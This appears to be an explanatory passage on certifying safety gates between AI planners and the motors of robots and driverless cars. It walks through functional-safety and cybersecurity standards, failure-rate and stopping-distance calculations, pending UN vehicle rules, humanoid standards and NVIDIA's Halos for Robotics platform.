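ISO 10218 is often a starting point for industrial robots. Its 2011 edition generally required performance level d with Category 3, unless a risk assessment justified something else. The 2025 edition specifies the requirements for individual safety functions more explicitly and also covers cybersecurity where an attack could affect the robot's safety.

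### Independence and shared causes

A certifier would need to establish that the order-picking robot's planner cannot disable the gate, bypass it or feed it false information. The certifier would check whether the gate has its own processor, power supply and clock, whether it reads the scanner over its own wires, and whether the planner's computer has another route to the motor drives. Autoware's gate would be hard to certify on these points because it shares a computer with the planner.

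The gate's own channels also have to be independent of each other. Suppose it has two, either of which can stop the arm, and each fails dangerously at a rate *λ* of 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the faults stay hidden until a yearly test, with *T* = 8,760 hours between tests, the combined rate is roughly

*λ*²*T* + *βλ*

The first term is the rate at which both channels fail in the same year by chance. The second covers shared causes, such as a voltage surge that destroys both channels, and *β* is the share of failures with such a cause. With *β* at 2%, the terms are 0.9 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁸, so shared causes account for most of the 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ total. With *β* at 10%, the total rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ and the gate drops from level e to level d. Keeping the channels separate would help more than using better components.

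ISO 13849-1 has a 100-point checklist of measures against failures with a shared cause, and a two-channel design needs at least 65 points. Using different technologies in the two channels earns 20 points, so a design with identical channels can still pass with 80. If both channels run the same program, a mistyped limit will be wrong in both. Neither the points nor the formula measures the risk of such a mistake, so the certifier also has to examine how the manufacturer wrote and tested the software.

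### Fixing the response time

The half-second in the definition determines where the scanner's boundary has to be. Machinery standards assume that people walk at 1.6 m/s. If the scanner takes 0.08 s to detect someone, the gate 0.02 s to react and the arm 0.4 s to stop, the worker covers

1.6 × (0.08 + 0.02 + 0.4) = 0.8 m

before the arm is at rest. The boundary must be at least that far from the arm, plus an allowance for reaching forward. If the gate occasionally took 0.2 s because a signature check had to wait for the processor, the distance would grow to about 1.1 m and the worker could reach a moving arm.

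Certifiers therefore need the longest possible response time, but published figures for new gates, such as Das's, are usually medians or percentiles. If 99% of checks finish within a stated time, a gate that handles 100 commands a second still exceeds that time about once a second, and the figure puts no limit on how long those slow checks take. One remedy is a watchdog, a separate timer that triggers the safe state if the gate hasn't answered within a set limit. The certifier can then use that limit in the calculation, but every check that exceeds it becomes a false denial.

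### Cars with and without a driver

For cars, ISO 26262 rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and whether the driver could keep control. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, or no level for minor hazards. False steering at motorway speed can kill, and motorway driving is common, so the hazard gets ASIL C if at least 90% of drivers could correct the car in time and ASIL D if fewer could. A steering limit such as openpilot's can lower the level only if there is a driver who will react.

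The hardware target for ASIL D is a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour. At that rate, a million cars each driven 400 hours a year would together have fewer than four such failures a year.

The standard lets engineers divide an ASIL D requirement between two independent parts. One permitted split gives the full ASIL D to one part and ordinary quality management to the other. A carmaker could use this split to put an uncertified neural planner behind a gate built to ASIL D, provided its analysis showed that no single fault could disable both.

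But ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and a neural network can miss a stopped lorry without malfunctioning. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, is broader and requires a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The manufacturer might claim that only authorised commands reach the steering, argue that the gate is the only device connected to it, and provide wiring diagrams and attack tests as evidence. An assessor would then look for gaps, such as a diagnostic socket missing from the diagrams. A safety case suits authorisation well because it can include claims for which nobody has a failure rate.

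UN Regulation 155 adds cybersecurity requirements. An approval authority examines how the carmaker manages cyber risks over a vehicle's life, and then how it has applied this process to the vehicle type. An annex matches threats with countermeasures, such as checking that incoming messages are authentic. Remote driving raises further questions because it lets people outside the car legitimately send it commands. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, a UN task force had amendments on remote operation on its agenda in September 2026.

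### The UN rules on driverless cars

Governments voted for two parallel texts on driverless systems at the UN's vehicle forum on 24 June 2026, but the regulation that will permit international approvals is not yet legally adopted. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the new regulation should enter into force in about a month. That timing fits the other text, a global technical regulation. Canadian law firm Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the technical regulation's rules become enforceable only after each country writes them into its own laws.

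The other text, draft UN Regulation No. 185, would let one country approve a type of driverless vehicle and others recognise the approval. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries object within six months. It therefore remains a draft until the end of January 2027.

Neither text is likely to set a separate pass mark for a command gate. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) quotes a co-chair of the drafting group as saying that the drafts rely more on safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests. A manufacturer has to show that its system drives at least as safely as a competent human, and a gate would be part of the evidence.

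The rules also don't address whether a vehicle has the right destination. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article from a vehicle-security company, notes that choosing a destination and planning a route fall outside the driving task that the technical regulation covers. A taxi could therefore meet the driving requirements even if it drove to the wrong town.

### Failure rates and attackers

IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems, covers the attacks that performance levels and ASILs leave out. It grades protection by the attacker it should withstand:

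| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who causes a breach casually or by accident |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple methods and few resources |
| 3 | An attacker with sophisticated methods, moderate resources and knowledge of control systems |
| 4 | An attacker with sophisticated methods and extensive resources |

The group behind TRITON presumably belongs in level 4. No formula converts these levels into failures per hour, and a gate can have excellent electronics but no protection beyond level 1.

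Random faults and attacks also spread differently. If 6,000 robots have gates that fail dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, one gate will fail about every two years on average. But if all the robots accept the same signing key, a thief who copies it can send forged permissions to every robot in one night. A certifier who looks only at the failure rate would not ask whether each robot should have its own key.

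Assessing safety and security together also reveals conflicts between them. A security engineer may want every command to carry a valid code, while a safety engineer wants anyone nearby to be able to stop the robot without logging in. The gate can accept stop commands from anyone and require permission only for movement. An intruder can then stop the robot, which is usually less harmful than moving it without permission if it is a factory arm, but not if it is a surgical robot or a driverless car.

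The European Union plans to let cybersecurity certificates count towards machine approval. A machine certified under a recognised EU scheme is presumed to meet the requirements on protection against corruption and on control systems, as far as the certificate covers them. The certificate could show that the signature check resists forgery, but not that the arm stops within half a second.

### Security updates

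Attack methods improve, so a gate that was secure when the certifier approved it may need a software update a year later, which changes the program the certifier examined. According to iTeh Standards, a standards distributor, the EU rule requires a new conformity assessment after any substantial physical or digital modification that affects safety.

Legally, a modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain new protective measures necessary. A planned update that fixes a flaw in the signature check should not qualify. But if a notified body has examined the design, the manufacturer normally has to tell it about changes that could affect compliance and get further approval. If the update needs that approval, every machine runs with the known flaw until it is granted.

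Separating the parts that need frequent updates from those that need none can shorten the delay. The excavator's gate, for example, could keep the mechanical limits and the final stop in a small unit that never changes, and put signatures and revocations in a second unit. An update to the second unit would still need testing, but the certifier could rely on earlier evidence for the first. A hard-wired safe torque off circuit is the extreme case, since it has no software to update.

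Manufacturers also have to make sure the new version doesn't refuse commands the old one accepted. EU law requires a log of safety software versions uploaded after sale, which must remain available for five years. If robots begin to stop unexpectedly, the log can show whether the problem started with an update.

### When a refusal is the hazard

A false denial by the gate delays a parcel on the order-picking arm, but it can kill if it blocks a steering command that a driverless car needs on a bend. A certifier would therefore treat keeping the car's steering available as a second safety function with its own level. This function conflicts with the first, which is to block unauthorised commands.

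Suppose each channel of a gate wrongly refuses commands at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. With two channels, either of which can refuse, false denials occur at 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in about six years of continuous driving. That is 2,000 times the ASIL D limit. Adding a third channel and following the majority means that two channels have to be wrong at once. If the car detects a disagreement immediately and a workshop repairs the faulty channel within 24 hours, the rate falls to

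6 × (10⁻⁵)² × 24 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

This is still slightly above the limit, even without counting failures that share a cause. Three copies of a signature check, for example, would all reject commands at once if the key expired. Voting protects against a broken channel, but not against a bad rule that every channel applies correctly.

A pre-approved stopping manoeuvre avoids some of this, but the certifier must also assess the manoeuvre, including its sensors and the software that carries it out.

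### Unauthorised acts that injure nobody

Machinery law defines a safety function by the risk it reduces, and risk in terms of injury or damage to health. A robot that takes a package to Room 103 instead of Room 101 hurts nobody, so blocking the trip isn't a safety function. A manufacturer doesn't need a performance level or an outside assessment to sell a gate that blocks such trips.

The European Union prohibits the control systems of self-evolving machines from causing actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space". A trip to the wrong room could count as such an action, but a harmless detour would probably not break the law, because the requirements generally apply only where a corresponding hazard exists.

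In the hospital example, the signature check might be a safety function for some packages and only a convenience for others. If the robot delivers urgent medicine to Station 103 instead of Station 101, the patient at Station 101 could be injured. A hospital that relies on the check for urgent drugs should ask the manufacturer to include missed deliveries in the risk assessment. Otherwise, it may buy a robot with a certified collision stop but a destination check that no certifier has examined.

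For ordinary goods, buyers will have to set their own requirements. A warehouse operator could specify in its contract how often a robot may accept an unsigned destination during an attack test, and how often it may refuse a signed one. The buyer could check test results against these limits, though they would not be failure rates in the sense of ISO 13849.

### An uncertified planner behind a certified gate

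If the order-picking robot's gate meets its required safety level, protecting the worker from a moving arm doesn't require certifying the AI planner. The company can replace the planner every month as long as the gate, scanner and stopping time stay the same.

This protection covers only hazards that the gate can sense. The planner might misread an order and have the arm put drain cleaner in a food parcel. The scanner would detect no person in the marked area, the arm would move normally, and a customer could be poisoned the next day. A better scanner would not help, because the gate would need data on the bottle's contents and the customer's order.

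The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to eliminate hazards where possible before adding protective devices. Here, the company could keep drain cleaner off any shelf the arm can reach. That restriction would be far easier for a certifier to check than a network that classifies bottles. But it would also limit what the robot can do, and such restrictions get harder to find as the robot's work becomes more varied. A robot that helps in a home kitchen, for example, has to handle knives, boiling water and cleaning products, often near children.

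A certificate should therefore specify the hazards it covers. A robot's collision stop may be certified to level d even though nobody has assessed the robot for handling hot liquids.

### Robots that have to balance

Existing standards fit humanoids poorly. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or stable without active control. According to BSI, Britain's standards body, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover robots in industry. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies, most of which concentrated on physical safety and paid less attention to cybersecurity and standards.

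ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the industrial part of this gap. ISO lists it as a committee draft, so its requirements can still change. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which points to completion in mid-2028, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, an article by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting. The standard will cover workplaces closed to the public, so it won't apply to a humanoid in a home or a shop. A planned second part will cover integrating these robots into particular applications.

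Manufacturers can't wait for it, because the Machinery Regulation applies to industrial humanoids from January 2027. The law makes some allowance for machines that need power to stand. It allows an emergency stop to trigger protective movements, so a humanoid could perhaps kneel before its motors lose power. The manufacturer would have to show that kneeling works from every posture the robot might be in when somebody presses the button, including on stairs and while carrying a heavy box. The robot can also stay powered while stopped for operational reasons, if something monitors the stop.

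### NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics

On 22 June, NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, the largest industry attempt so far to make AI-driven robots certifiable. It combines a computing module called IGX Thor, safety software called Halos OS and a laboratory that inspects customers' products. IGX Thor runs AI models in one part of the chip and safety logic in another, the "safety island", which has its own power, clock and connections. Running a gate on the safety island could give it much of the independence that certifiers look for, but both parts are in the same module, so heat or impact could affect both.

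NVIDIA's publications mix finished assessments with planned ones:

| Item | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| IGX Thor, Halos OS and the sensor link, for robots | TÜV Rheinland, a certifier, was inspecting their readiness for certification |
| Thor chip and Halos Core, the base software, for cars | TÜV SÜD had inspected them under ISO 26262 |
| Safety concept for loading trailers with forklifts | TÜV Rheinland had inspected the concept |
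| NVIDIA's inspection laboratory | Had accreditation as an inspection body |
| Digit, a humanoid from the company Agility | Final outside certification still to come |
| Halos Core for IGX, and software for external cameras | Available in early access |

Accounts differ on whether the car software is certified. The press release refers to TÜV SÜD's "inspection", while Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026) reports that Halos Core is certified. NVIDIA's technical description also calls the software certified to automotive safety standards. Even if the car software is certified, that doesn't certify a robot.

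According to the same description, the safety island is "SIL 3 capable", meaning engineers can use it in a SIL 3 function if everything else qualifies. The protocol on the sensor link is rated SIL 2, so a function that relies on a single such link could reach SIL 2 at most. Agility also wants to meet ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. It offers guidance but sets no requirements, so meeting it is a weaker claim than meeting ISO 13849.

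NVIDIA's laboratory inspects how well a customer has integrated NVIDIA's own platform. The customer then takes the report to an outside certifier, which can reuse the findings. This should save small robot companies a lot of work. But NVIDIA has an interest in the result, and a mistake in the shared platform could end up in many companies' robots, so the outside certifier should not treat the report's findings as settled.

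In September, Agility unveiled a humanoid designed to work safely close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Safety is the design's aim, and the ISO standard that a certifier might use to assess such a robot is still a draft.

The Halos trailer-loading concept shows how a gate could come to depend on sensors outside the robot. Autonomous forklifts often move very slowly inside a trailer because their sensors misclassify cargo and walls as obstacles. NVIDIA's system uses cameras in the building to check for people. If the loading area is empty and the forklift is inside the trailer, logic on the safety island mutes the forklift's own safety system. When a worker steps into the area, it switches that system back on.

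Unlike an ordinary gate, which adds a barrier between the AI and the motors, this one turns off the forklift's onboard protection when an AI reports that nobody is there. If the camera software misses a worker, the forklift drives on without that protection. The AI is therefore part of the trusted base. NVIDIA addresses this with a monitor that checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and unfamiliar conditions, such as dim lighting, and restores the protection when it finds any of them. But the monitor may not catch the error if the image is clear and the network fails to recognise a crouching person.

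The system also discards reports that arrive too late, to avoid acting on old information. If the late report is of a worker entering the area, discarding it could leave the protection off. A safer design would restore the protection whenever the system lacks fresh confirmation that the area is empty. A certifier would also need the maximum time between a worker's first step into the area and the return of the forklift's protection, but NVIDIA's description doesn't give it. At 2 m/s, a one-second delay lets the forklift travel another 2 m before its own sensors can begin to stop it.
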